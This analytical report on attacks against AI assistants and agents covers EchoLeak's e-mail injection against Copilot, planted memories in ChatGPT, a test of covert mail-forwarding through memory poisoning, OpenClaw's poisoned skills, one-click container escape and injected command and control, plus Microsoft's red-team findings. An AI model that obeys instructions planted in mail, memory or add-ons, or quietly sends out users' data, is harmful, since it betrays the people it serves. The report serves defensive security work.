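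Ravia proposes a new class for the attack, the LLM scope violation, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compares the e-mail to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch something for it. Here the more privileged program is Copilot, which can read company files that a stranger has no right to see.

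He accepts that indirect prompt injection is the best existing label but argues that defenders need more specific ones. His example is the buffer overflow, an old kind of flaw in which a program writes past the space reserved for some data. Once programmers had a separate name for overflows on the stack, a region of memory, they could develop a defence for that case called a stack canary, a marker value that the program checks for signs of overwriting.

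This is a good argument for having the term "scope violation". The classifier checked the e-mail's phrasing, which was harmless. A check for outside text drawing on inside data would not depend on phrasing. But such a check is harder to build than a canary. A program can compare a canary with its original value, but nothing in a model's stream of tokens records which sentence led it to use a particular file. Aim Labs says it has developed a guardrail against scope violations, which gives it a commercial reason to want a separate category.

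The term is weaker as a claim to a new technique. The ChatGPT attack of May 2023 already fits Ravia's definition, because text on a public web page made the model use a private conversation without the user's consent. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an "extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft had also adopted the usual defences, but gaps in two of them let the data out. This attack chain would have failed if the link filter had recognised every form of link, or if no service on the allowed list had relayed requests.

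EchoLeak is therefore best understood as a new path for a known technique. Microsoft had not known that data could leave through Teams, but the Bard attack had used the same idea with a Google domain. Ravia's claim to the first zero-click vulnerability also needs its qualifier, "in a major AI application", because researchers who attacked an e-mail assistant in March 2024 had already called their attack zero-click.

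### How the catalogues classify it

OWASP later listed EchoLeak under agent goal hijack in its agentic list. In MITRE's ATLAS, the parts of the attack chain fall under separate techniques: indirect prompt injection, RAG poisoning and LLM response rendering. In the July 2026 release, MITRE rated all three as "demonstrated", the level that red-team evidence supports.

Analysts classify the attack very differently. Ravia finds three of OWASP's categories for language-model applications in the attack chain. Reddy and Gujral, using the 2023 edition, find five: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, disclosure of sensitive information, and overreliance. Microsoft's entry in the public vulnerability record, CVE-2025-32711, lists the flaw under a general class of injection weaknesses that also covers software without AI. An organisation that measures test coverage by counting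 categories could count this attack once, three times or five times.

### Severity, harm and repair

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) gives the reasoning behind both scores. Both organizations judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network, without an account or any action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. Microsoft also judged that the harm could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data, but the database's analysts disagreed on both points.

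No customer is known to have been harmed. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and three days after disclosure the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation. Microsoft ran the servers involved and was well placed to look for signs of an attack, but Ravia does not explain how it checked. An employee would probably not have noticed an attack, because the visible result could look like a broken image.

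The repair took about four months. Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Aim Labs and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral refer to "emergency patches", which is hard to reconcile with their own timeline, where the first repair work appears in April. Aim Labs had reported several attack chains, which may explain some of the delay.

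Ravia believes that no setting available to an administrator would have prevented the attack before Microsoft fixed the flaw. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers weren't involved in that either. A company that had recorded Copilot as an internal tool, reachable only by its staff, was wrong about its own security for months and had no way to find out.

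Outsiders know less about what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral mention two reported measures. One removes embedded images and links of the overlooked form from incoming outside content. The other lets customers stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. They mention no change to the Teams service.

The first measure closes a gap in a filter, while the second changes which content can appear together in the model's context. The second is more fundamental but makes the product less useful, because an employee may well want Copilot to compare a customer's e-mail with an internal project plan.

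Reddy and Gujral also rate eight possible defences against the steps of the attack. They expect controls on outgoing data, such as strict limits on the addresses a page may contact, to stop the leak, but they rate separating outside content from inside content as insufficient. They may be underrating separation, because they also write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The ratings are best taken as informed opinion, since Reddy and Gujral refer to "our tests" when explaining them but state that they ran no experiments.

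### What a completed checklist can hide

In January 2025, a reviewer checking Copilot against a list of known risks could have found a control for every relevant one. Copilot had a classifier to detect prompt injection, a filter to remove outside links, a list of allowed domains to keep images from leaking data, and references to show where answers came from. Each control would probably have passed a simple test. The classifier would have flagged a typical injection, the filter would have removed an ordinary outside link from the answer, and an image from an unknown domain would not have loaded.

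Passing several such tests can produce unwarranted confidence. If the classifier, the link filter and the domain list each stopped 90% of attacks and their failures were independent, only 0.1³, or one attack in a thousand, would get past all three. That calculation applies to an attacker who sends random attempts and never learns from them. Aim Labs worked on one control at a time. Once it had found a form of link that the filter missed, that form kept working while the team searched the list of allowed domains. An attacker who can work this way needs only enough patience to find one gap in each control.

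To find the path, a reviewer would have had to ask whether the link filter covers every form of link that the display accepts, and whether any service on the allowed list can contact other servers. The second question is about Teams and SharePoint, which a team testing an AI assistant might easily have considered out of scope.

Some security specialists would object that EchoLeak is an ordinary product bug. Incomplete filters and trusted services that relay requests are old problems in web security. Reddy and Gujral themselves match the relay to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests for them. That category is in OWASP's 2021 list for web applications. Microsoft fixed the flaw as it would fix any other, and the attack chain no longer works.

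The objection is right about how the data got out. Good web security testing could have found both gaps without any knowledge of language models, and owners of AI products should have that testing done. But an attacker could have done little with the two gaps alone. An outsider could not see the company's files, so someone or something inside had to select the sensitive details, write them into a web address and put that address where the employee's browser would load it. Copilot did this because it followed instructions in an e-mail.

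If EchoLeak was only a bug, the risk ended in May 2025, but if it was one use of a general technique, the model is still just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions, and the attack will work again once someone finds another overlooked way to send data out. The earlier leaks from ChatGPT and Bard support the second view, since they involved different companies and different gaps but the same model behaviour. An owner can test for this by placing a hostile e-mail in the assistant's context, as if the classifier had missed it, and having the red team look for any remaining way to get data out.

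## Agent memory, settings and add-ons: from ATLAS in 2025 to OpenClaw in 2026

The EchoLeak e-mail could do harm only when Copilot retrieved it from the mailbox to answer a question. A false note in an assistant's memory, such as a fake change of address for the user's accountant, remains even after the user deletes the e-mail that planted it.

By the time the assistant uses such a note, nothing may show where it came from, so it looks like something the user once said. The chance of success is a product of three factors:

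P(success) = P(stored) × P(recalled, if stored) × P(obeyed, if recalled)

A test that ends when the conversation ends can measure only the first of these.

### False memories in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to its free and most of its paid plans that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Within three months of the February release, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that e-mails, blog posts and documents could create memories without the user's intent. He made ChatGPT remember that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted the Earth was flat, and ChatGPT used these false details in later conversations, according to a press account quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*.

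OpenAI closed Rehberger's report, calling it a "safety" issue and not a security one, according to TechSpot. He then built an attack with a more obvious victim. In *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he explains how one injection could plant a memory in the ChatGPT app for macOS. From then on, the app sent the attacker everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered, in every new chat.

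OpenAI already had a defence against such leaks. Since late 2023, a service had checked whether links and images were safe for the app to display. It protects users only if every version of the app uses it and blocks whatever it marks as unsafe. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 so that memories could no longer be used to send data out, but Rehberger noted that hostile content could still plant memories.

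Later work on ChatGPT supports his view. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a file that writes instructions into ChatGPT's memory when the user shares it. ChatGPT then carries out the attacker's task before it answers each question. Rehberger's first report had described an entry point, and his second described a single leak that used it. OpenAI treated only the second as a security problem and fixed only that leak.

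### Microsoft's test of an e-mail assistant

These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it succeeded. Microsoft's AI red team published a small measurement in April 2025, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. The test used an e-mail assistant built for the purpose on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant had separate stores for procedures, past events and facts, with tools to read and write them, and it decided for itself what to remember. It could reply to each incoming e-mail, notify the user or do nothing.

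The team first sent one poisoned e-mail containing an instruction to forward messages about internal code and APIs to an address outside the company. Thirty test e-mails followed, ten for each of the three actions. All ten that called for a reply were about code and APIs.

| Phase | Instructions to the assistant | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | 4 of 10 |
| Modified | Search memory before replying to any e-mail, and save relevant new information | Over 80% |

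Every failure in the baseline happened because the assistant replied without checking its memory. In terms of the formula, recall was about 40%, and the assistant obeyed the note every time it recalled it. After the change, the assistant checked its memory before every reply, so the remaining failures must have happened because the search missed the note or the assistant ignored it.

The attacker did nothing to cause the doubling in the success rate. A developer might well have made the same change to stop the assistant from forgetting things, and an owner who had tested the assistant before the change would then be relying on a success rate half the true one. How reliably the assistant consults its memory affects both how useful and how dangerous that memory is.

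The figures are rough. Four successes in ten trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true rate, and Bryan and colleagues don't give the number of trials behind the second rate. They tested only one model, in a system they built. Their sample e-mail also appears to come from a coworker, so the test provides little evidence about whether the assistant would store the same request from a stranger.

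The wording of the poisoned e-mail affected whether anyone would notice the forwarding. When the e-mail simply asked the assistant to forward the thread, the assistant often mentioned this in its reply. A revised e-mail asked an ordinary question about missing documentation, then presented the forwarding as a new procedure to follow "quietly". The assistant answered the sender first and forwarded the thread afterwards. It still handled unrelated e-mails correctly, so a general performance test would have shown nothing wrong.

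Microsoft called memory poisoning "particularly insidious" and proposed several remedies. One is to require outside authentication or validation before the assistant saves anything. This addresses the first factor in the formula, but if the user does the validating, they may tire of the requests and approve them without reading. Bryan and colleagues list such fatigue as a separate failure mode. Another remedy is to check whether a recalled note is relevant and accurate, but the poisoned note might pass this check because it was highly relevant to e-mails about code and read like office procedure.

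Restricting the format of memories is cruder but easier to enforce. A field that can hold only the name of an airline can't store a forwarding rule. However, the assistant can then no longer remember things its developer didn't foresee, which is much of the reason for giving it memory. Microsoft also recommended letting users inspect and edit what the assistant has stored, which would at least help with cleaning up after an attack.

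According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the company's 2025 taxonomy classed memory poisoning as an existing failure mode that agents make worse.

### From findings to ATLAS entries

MITRE added the sub-technique for poisoned memory to ATLAS in September 2025, a year after Rehberger published his attack. It was one of a group of entries that MITRE prepared with Zenity. Zenity had collected attacks on agents, from its own research and from work published by others, in an open-source catalogue called the AI Agents Attack Matrix. Five of the entries are the most relevant to what happened with OpenClaw a few months later.

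| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Example with an e-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Plants text that persists into future sessions | Adds a standing rule to forward invoices |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread | Plants instructions that last for the rest of one chat thread | Slips a rule into a long-running project discussion |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes a settings file, which affects every agent that shares it | Turns off confirmation before sending |
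| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Reads the keys to connected services from the agent's settings | Takes the key to the mailbox |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Hides data in the input to a legitimate tool | Puts a client list into a calendar invitation |

The release contained 15 new entries, which MITRE lists as seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. Zenity lists 14, a number that Vectra AI repeats, and claims joint credit for them. Zenity's list matches MITRE's except that it omits one sub-technique, "LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered".

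Zenity had also helped with eight techniques and four sub-techniques that March, according to its research arm, Zenity Labs. The company, which sells security for agents, was therefore involved in 26 entries in about six months. Rehberger's and Microsoft's work independently supports the memory entry, but with one company involved in so many entries, the new ones may mainly describe the workplace assistants that Zenity studies rather than agents in general.

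### OpenClaw as a test of the new entries

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own laptop or a rented server, takes requests through ordinary chat apps and can run commands on the machine. According to MITRE's *Protecting the Systems Behind Our Everyday* (2026), it can clear an inbox, send e-mails, manage a calendar and check its user in for flights. It was originally called Clawdbot, and became Moltbot and then OpenClaw within a few days in late January 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, put the number of users at over 100,000.

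MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February, covering four cases from the previous sixteen days. It is presumably the first of the Rapid Response Reports that Cunningham and Dotter mention.

| Date | Case | Finder | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Exposed control interfaces | Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher | An internet connection |
| 26 January | Poisoned skill | Researchers whom MITRE's report does not name | A user who installs an add-on |
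| 1 February | One-click code execution | A researcher whom MITRE's report does not name | A user who clicks a link |
| 3 February | Persistent command through injection | The security company HiddenLayer | An agent that reads a web page |

O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw installations by searching for the title of its control page on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. According to PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of the ATLAS record, the control page displayed the agent's configuration file, which held keys and tokens for Anthropic, Telegram, Slack and other services in plain text. He could also send the agent requests, and it printed the file containing its basic instructions when he asked for it. MITRE adds that he obtained root access, or full administrative control, inside the container, the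 isolated environment in which the agent ran.

Constantinescu (2026) points out in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* that the exposed panels were live administrative panels, not forgotten development pages. In *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, the University of Hong Kong warned its users about more than 900 installations that required no login.

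Leaving a control page unprotected is an old mistake, and ATLAS had listed the theft of credentials from an agent's configuration since its September release. A tester working from that release would have looked in the right file. This page was more useful to an intruder than most because whoever reached it could also use an agent with access to the owner's accounts.

### A skill that asks

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions and code that other people publish. In the second case, researchers put a skill with a hidden malicious prompt on ClawdHub, a public registry. When the agent used the skill, the prompt led it to run code the researchers chose on the user's machine. An attacker could have used the same method to steal passwords or files. MITRE says such a skill doesn't have to break into the system, because it can prompt the system to compromise its own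 security.

The skill's download count passed 4,000 within an hour. The researchers had exploited flaws in the registry's API to make the skill look trustworthy, and it is unclear from MITRE's account whether 4,000 people downloaded it or the researchers inflated the count. In either case, users can't safely treat a high download count as a recommendation, but only real downloads would imply thousands of exposed machines.

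Attackers could also use skills to reach the agent's memory. According to MITRE, skills ran with all of the agent's privileges and could write directly to its persistent memory. OpenClaw stored text from web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, without recording how far to trust each or setting an expiry date. Removing a bad skill might therefore leave its instructions in memory. Ten months earlier, Microsoft had recommended boundaries between kinds of memory, which would have helped here.

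### One click, and no model involved

In the third case, the victim clicks a link to a malicious web page. PromptRiskDB's *Escape to Host* includes the ATLAS record of the steps, which take only milliseconds:

1. A script on the page runs in the victim's browser and steals the token that proves the user's identity to OpenClaw's control interface.
2. The script opens a connection to OpenClaw's gateway. The gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, but the browser is on that computer.
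3. With the stolen token, the script logs in and changes the agent's configuration so that it no longer asks the user to confirm actions.
4. It moves the agent's commands out of the container and onto the host, the computer itself.
5. The attacker can now run any command there.

The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-25253 and, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

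The second step shows that restricting the control interface to the local machine was not enough, because it was still reachable through the owner's browser. An owner who heard about the exposed control pages in O'Reilly's case would probably have made that change and considered the problem solved.

No step in this chain depends on the language model. The model is never given a hostile instruction, so a filter against prompt injection would not have helped. The summary table in MITRE's report obscures this by describing links whose contents execute when the *agent* opens them. A defender relying on that description would restrict the agent's web browsing but not the user's browser.

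### An injection that keeps taking orders

HiddenLayer's researchers attacked OpenClaw through the model, using a web page with an indirect prompt injection that imitated the special markers OpenClaw uses to structure the model's input. The model treated the text as legitimate control information and silently called a tool that can run commands without restriction. This ran a script that added the attacker's instructions to the agent's future system prompts, the developer-level instructions at the start of each session. The attacker could then send the agent new orders from a remote server.

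HiddenLayer's approach differs from Microsoft's test in the middle factor of the formula. Microsoft's assistant had to search its memory and find the note, which it did only 40% of the time at first. A system prompt is part of every session, so the agent always "recalls" what it contains. HiddenLayer's approach is harder to start, because it needs a command to run on the machine, but it is much more dependable afterwards.

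Security specialists call this continuing remote control "command and control". Intruders normally need to install their own program to receive orders, but here the user had already installed a program that could receive them, with permission to contact the internet and run commands.

### Demonstrations, with one complication

MITRE calls the four cases "critical incidents", but it labels all four as exercises in its ATLAS data, and none is known to have involved a criminal. Three look like normal security research, in which a researcher builds an attack to demonstrate a weakness. O'Reilly's case differs because he entered installations that belonged to other people. He intended it as a demonstration, but the exposed keys were real, and anyone who ran the same search could have taken them. His work also falls outside red teaming in the strict sense, which requires the owner's agreement.

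Evidence of actual attacks on OpenClaw's users at the time came mainly from companies that sell security products or advice. Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* refers to "active threats", including malicious extensions, and Tech Jacks Solutions mentions campaigns to steal the credentials that OpenClaw stored in plain text. Malicious add-ons for agents in general are better documented. According to PromptRiskDB, ATLAS grades agent tool poisoning as realized, its highest level of maturity, because of the backdoor in postmark-mcp.

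All this makes the announcement of the investigation look overconfident. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes that the team had deduced the techniques "that adversaries rely on". But the team looked for techniques that recurred in the four cases and used maturity as a stand-in for real-world likelihood. Four demonstrations chosen by researchers who wanted to show something striking can reveal which weaknesses connect to one another, but not what attackers usually do.

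### Seven new techniques?

MITRE also claims to have discovered "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw", but states in the next sentence of its report that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. These statements can't both be true as written. MITRE probably means that it added seven entries to ATLAS because of OpenClaw, and that other systems had already suffered the same kinds of attack.

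The report does not identify the seven new techniques. Its main table has 14 rows of techniques, and at least eight of them are not new. Prompt injection had been in ATLAS since 2023, and five others date from the September 2025 release. Two more, harvesting credentials and destroying data through an agent's tools, were added in what Zenity calls the first ATLAS update of 2026. SecuritySenses, a security news site, lists that update under January. That leaves at most six new rows, so at least one of the seven must be missing from the table.

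MITRE's ID numbers for ATLAS techniques are a better clue. The January techniques go up to number 101. Techniques 104 to 108 closely fit the OpenClaw cases, and Vectra AI dates 104 and 105 to the February release.

| Probable new entry | Matching OpenClaw case | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool (104) | Poisoned skill | The postmark-mcp backdoor |
| Escape to Host (105) | One-click code execution | ATT&CK technique T1611 |
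| Exploitation for Credential Access (106) | One-click code execution | ATT&CK technique of the same name |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion (107) | One-click code execution | ATT&CK technique T1211 |
| AI Agent, used for command and control (108) | Persistent command through injection | None that matches closely |

The remaining two are less certain, but the best candidates are a sub-technique for supply-chain compromise through agent tools and an entry on taking over a machine by controlling its agent. In PromptRiskDB, the record for the first includes the poisoned skill, and the record for the second includes HiddenLayer's case. Both could have entered ATLAS in a later release, so this list of seven is a reconstruction and not MITRE's own.

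Three of the five probable entries came from ATT&CK. The ATLAS definition in MITRE's *Exploitation for Credential Access* repeats the ATT&CK wording. ATT&CK's example is a flaw, patched by Microsoft in 2014, that let an attacker forge the tickets Windows networks use for logging in. Escape to Host was already known in AI software. Its ATLAS record in PromptRiskDB also includes LLMSmith, a 2025 exercise in which researchers found 20 remote code execution flaws in 11 frameworks for building language-model applications, and showed that prompt injection could exploit them in applications on the public internet.

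Copying techniques from ATT&CK into ATLAS is still useful. A team that plans its tests from ATLAS alone might have spent January testing prompts and never tried to break out of the container. But the three entries were new only to ATLAS, so an organisation that already tested its ordinary software against ATT&CK learned little from them except that agents need the same tests.

Publishing a poisoned tool is closer to being specific to agents, because the harmful part can be a plain-language sentence instead of code. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* lists OpenClaw's registry as one place where this can happen. But attackers had poisoned software registries for years, and the practice had already reached agents with postmark-mcp.

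The command and control entry has the strongest claim to describing a new technique. The definition in MITRE's *AI Agent* covers an attacker who changes an agent's behaviour by prompt injection, keeps control through its memory or configuration, and uses its tools to fetch and run further orders. The most similar case in the pre-OpenClaw catalogue is SesameOp, a backdoor that passed its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API. In Zenity's account of SesameOp, the AI service was the channel for the messages, whereas in HiddenLayer's case the victim's own agent received the messages and acted on them. A security team looking for unfamiliar programs would see only an approved one doing roughly what it was installed to do. All the components were known, though, and Rehberger had already used a planted memory to make an assistant serve an attacker across sessions.

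### Defences, and three blanks

MITRE's table gives mitigations for 11 of the 14 techniques. The main ones are these:

| Technique | Mitigations in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Context poisoning (memory and thread) | Memory hardening, separation of components, logging, guardrails, two kinds of limits on the agent's permissions |
| Prompt injection | Guardrails, no tool use on the strength of untrusted data |
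| Supply-chain compromise through AI software | Limits on tools' permissions |
| Theft of credentials from tools or configuration | Limits on tools' and agents' permissions |
| Exfiltration through tools | Human approval, guardrails, no tool use on the strength of untrusted data |
| Malicious link | "Still Under Investigation" |
| Escape to Host | "Still Under Investigation" |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | "Still Under Investigation" |

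Together, the three blanks cover the one-click attack, from the link to the changed settings to the escape. Two of them have long-established defences outside AI, such as requiring the gateway to check which website a connection comes from, so "under investigation" does not necessarily mean that no defence was known.

The blank for configuration is the most serious. MITRE lists changes to an agent's configuration among the most common techniques in its investigation, and the technique had been in ATLAS for more than four months. Several of the other mitigations also depend on the configuration. Human approval is the recommended defence against exfiltration and destructive commands, but in OpenClaw this requirement was a setting, and the one-click attack switched it off. An organisation could require human approval, test it successfully and still lose it in the first milliseconds of an attack.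 A red team should therefore test such a control twice, once as configured and once after trying to change the file that turns it on.

Progress after February is difficult to judge from public data. PromptRiskDB's May 2026 copy of ATLAS lists no mitigations for Escape to Host, and its page *Exploitation for Defense Evasion* lists none either. Its page *AI Agent Context Poisoning* lists one, while the February report named six for that technique. Either MITRE had not yet added the report's advice to ATLAS, or the copy is incomplete.

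OpenClaw runs wherever its user installed it, so each user also has to apply the defences by updating the software, restricting access to the control page and checking what the memory contains. Microsoft, by contrast, could fix Copilot on its own servers and protect every customer at once. An employer whose staff have installed OpenClaw on work computers may not know that there is anything to update, and would first have to add the agent to its list of assets. The University of Hong Kong's alert could help only readers who already knew they were running OpenClaw.

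## A year of Microsoft red teaming and seven new failure modes

Microsoft's AI Red Team, set up in 2018, works on a much larger scale than Aim Labs, which attacked a single product, or MITRE's OpenClaw investigation, which covered four cases. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, covering over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. Agents are not a separate category, although some of the copilots and plugins could presumably act through tools.

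The team has also drawn up a list of the ways agents fail. It published the first edition in April 2025 and a second, with seven additions, on 4 June 2026.

### How the team records a finding

The team describes its findings with a fixed set of fields, which makes it possible to compare a flaw in a video service with one in a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues published five completed records, including this one:

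| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | A generative AI application that processes videos |
| Actor | The person whom the team imitates | A hostile user |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages and methods of the attack, with catalogue numbers where possible | Reconnaissance by active scanning (T1595), initial access through a public-facing application (T1190), privilege escalation through a software flaw (T1068) |
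| Procedure | The steps that reproduce the attack | Scan the application's services, send a crafted video file, watch the reply for details of internal resources |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Server-side request forgery |
| Impact | The resulting harm | Unauthorised privilege escalation |

The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. A crafted file could make the server send requests to internal systems that the attacker could not reach directly. The application's developers removed the flaw by updating FFmpeg. They also moved the program into an isolated environment with no access to network resources, which should limit the damage from any future flaws.

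The red team's job ends with the finding, and product teams develop the fix. Microsoft describes red teaming as a first step, followed by work to measure, manage and govern the risk. The published record doesn't include the product's name, the test date or any mention of a retest, so outsiders cannot check whether the isolation works.

All three technique numbers come from ATT&CK, and the attack didn't involve a language model. It exploited a new instance of an old weakness, but a team that tested only the model would have missed it.

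The actor can also be someone who means no harm. In one of the five cases, the team played a distressed user talking to a chatbot. In another, it played an ordinary user asking an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss". The team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand.

The catalogues were little help with these two cases. The record for the chatbot lists "LLM Roleplaying" as a technique, without a catalogue number, and the record for the image generator lists only access to the model. ATLAS and ATT&CK describe what attackers do, so they have few entries for failures that happen without an attacker. A missing number may therefore mean that a catalogue has a gap, or only that the failure is outside its scope.

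### Choosing where to look

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, even though it comes last in the record. For an e-mail assistant, a team might start with the possibility that private mail reaches a stranger and work backwards through every route that could lead to it. A team that starts with a collection of known attacks will mainly find out which of them work.

The possible impacts depend partly on what the model can do. Large models can often read base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and symbols, so an attacker can use it to disguise an instruction. A small model may not understand the encoding, so testing it this way would waste time. While testing Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the team found that the larger ones generally followed instructions better, and it warns that this may also make them easier to manipulate. Replacing an assistant's model with a more capable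 one may therefore enlarge its attack surface, even if nothing else changes.

The impacts also depend on where the model is used. A model poses much less risk when it helps people write fiction than when it summarises patients' records.

Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Microsoft's 2020 exercise against Azure used a stolen model to craft misleading inputs offline. Attackers don't get that kind of access to most commercial AI systems, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that they seldom need it. One model that takes both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the team overlaid the same kind of request on an image.

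They also cite a study of 100 phishing pages that appeared to have evaded a machine-learning classifier. The criminals behind the pages had used methods such as cropping, masking and stretching logos.

In another operation, the team combined three steps:

1. It learned the names of internal functions by writing prompts in a language for which models have little training data.
2. It used an indirect prompt injection to make the system write a script that called those functions.
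3. It ran the script and extracted a user's private data.

The team wrote all the prompts by hand. The steps needed no advanced mathematics, but the team had to understand the whole system to see how the steps fitted together. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no success rates for comparing simple and sophisticated attacks. They also recommend trying simple attacks first, so their operations will have found more of the weaknesses that simple attacks exploit.

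Automation helped the team test more broadly. The team's open-source tool, PyRIT, can rewrite prompts in different encodings, carry out an attack over several turns of conversation and score the replies. It can also repeat an attack many times so that testers can estimate how often the attack succeeds.

People still have to choose what PyRIT looks for. It can try thousands of ways to reach a goal, but a person has to think of testing, for example, how a chatbot replies to a grieving user. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a language model used for scoring can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but it is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has relied on experts.

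### From forecasts to tests of deployed agents

In the 2025 edition of the list of agent failures, Bryan and colleagues describe 27 failure modes. Sixteen concern security, meaning a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and eleven concern safety, meaning harm to users or society. Bryan and colleagues class ten as novel because they occur only in agents, and the rest as existing failures that agents make more likely or more serious.

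All six novel security failures involve systems in which several agents work together. In one scenario, a group of agents makes decisions by vote, and an attacker adds ten agents that always vote the same way. In another, a prompt makes one agent end its output with "STOP", which the surrounding software treats as a command to end the whole process.

These scenarios are illustrations, not reports of attacks. The 2025 edition measures only one attack, the memory-poisoning test on an e-mail assistant. Microsoft now describes that edition as largely forward-looking, based on interviews with practitioners, analysis across the company and early experience. But when Microsoft announced it in 2025, it listed internal red teaming of its own agents as the first of three sources. Bryan and colleagues also mention reviewing code and testing systems to make them fail. The 2026 edition therefore rests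 on more testing of deployed agents, but the 2025 edition also drew on testing.

Microsoft gives four reasons for the revision:

- Open-source agent frameworks spread faster than security teams could prepare for. Its example is OpenClaw, whose skills marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools. In 2025, 99 CVEs appeared for MCP-related software.
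- Computer-use agents, which operate a screen much as a person would, moved from research into production.
- The red team completed twelve months of engagements with deployed agents.

Only the last of these is evidence from Microsoft's own red teaming. Microsoft writes that the engagements confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others, but it doesn't identify any of the falsified ones in its announcement. That information would have been especially useful to owners who had planned their defences around the 2025 edition.

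The table compares the seven additions with earlier public work.

| Added failure mode | Mechanism | Close earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component brings in plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour | OWASP: agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (December 2025) |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | OWASP: agent goal hijack (December 2025) |
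| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent doesn't check | OWASP: insecure inter-agent communication (December 2025) |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Images or screen elements carry instructions that a person wouldn't notice | Microsoft: a request placed over an image (January 2025) |
| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong | ATLAS: context poisoning of a thread (September 2025) |
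| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious tool server exploits trust within the protocol, for example by overriding the behaviour of trusted servers | ATLAS: agent tool poisoning (by May 2026) |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals details of its tools, instructions or memory, which help an attacker to plan | ATLAS: discovery of an agent's configuration (September 2025) |

Some of these matches are approximate. ATLAS's thread poisoning involves planted instructions, whereas Microsoft's version also includes data that merely biases the agent's reasoning. In the earlier image case, the user was the attacker, but with a computer-use agent, an outsider can put the image on a web page and wait for somebody else's agent to view it.

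Most of the seven failure modes were new to Microsoft's list but already in public catalogues. This is consistent with Microsoft's use of "novel", which it applies to failures that occur only in agents. The visual attack comes closest to a new attack surface, because anything the agent can see on the screen may become an input, including text too small for a person to read.

The overlap with OWASP's agentic list is weak independent confirmation, because Microsoft helped review that list and may have contributed some of the ideas before including them in its own.

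### Supply-chain compromise through plain language

The e-mail assistant's calendar add-on can illustrate how plain-language instructions get past a code review. If the owner installs it from a public registry, the attack could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker publishes the add-on, or takes over an existing one, and puts an instruction in the text that describes it.
2. The owner checks the add-on's code and finds nothing wrong, because the code is harmless.
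3. The harness loads the description into the model's context so that the model knows when to use the add-on.
4. The model follows the attacker's instruction along with the genuine ones.
5. The agent carries out the instruction with its own permissions, perhaps through its mail tool and not the calendar.

The add-on itself may never have to run, so a review of what its code can do would miss the danger.

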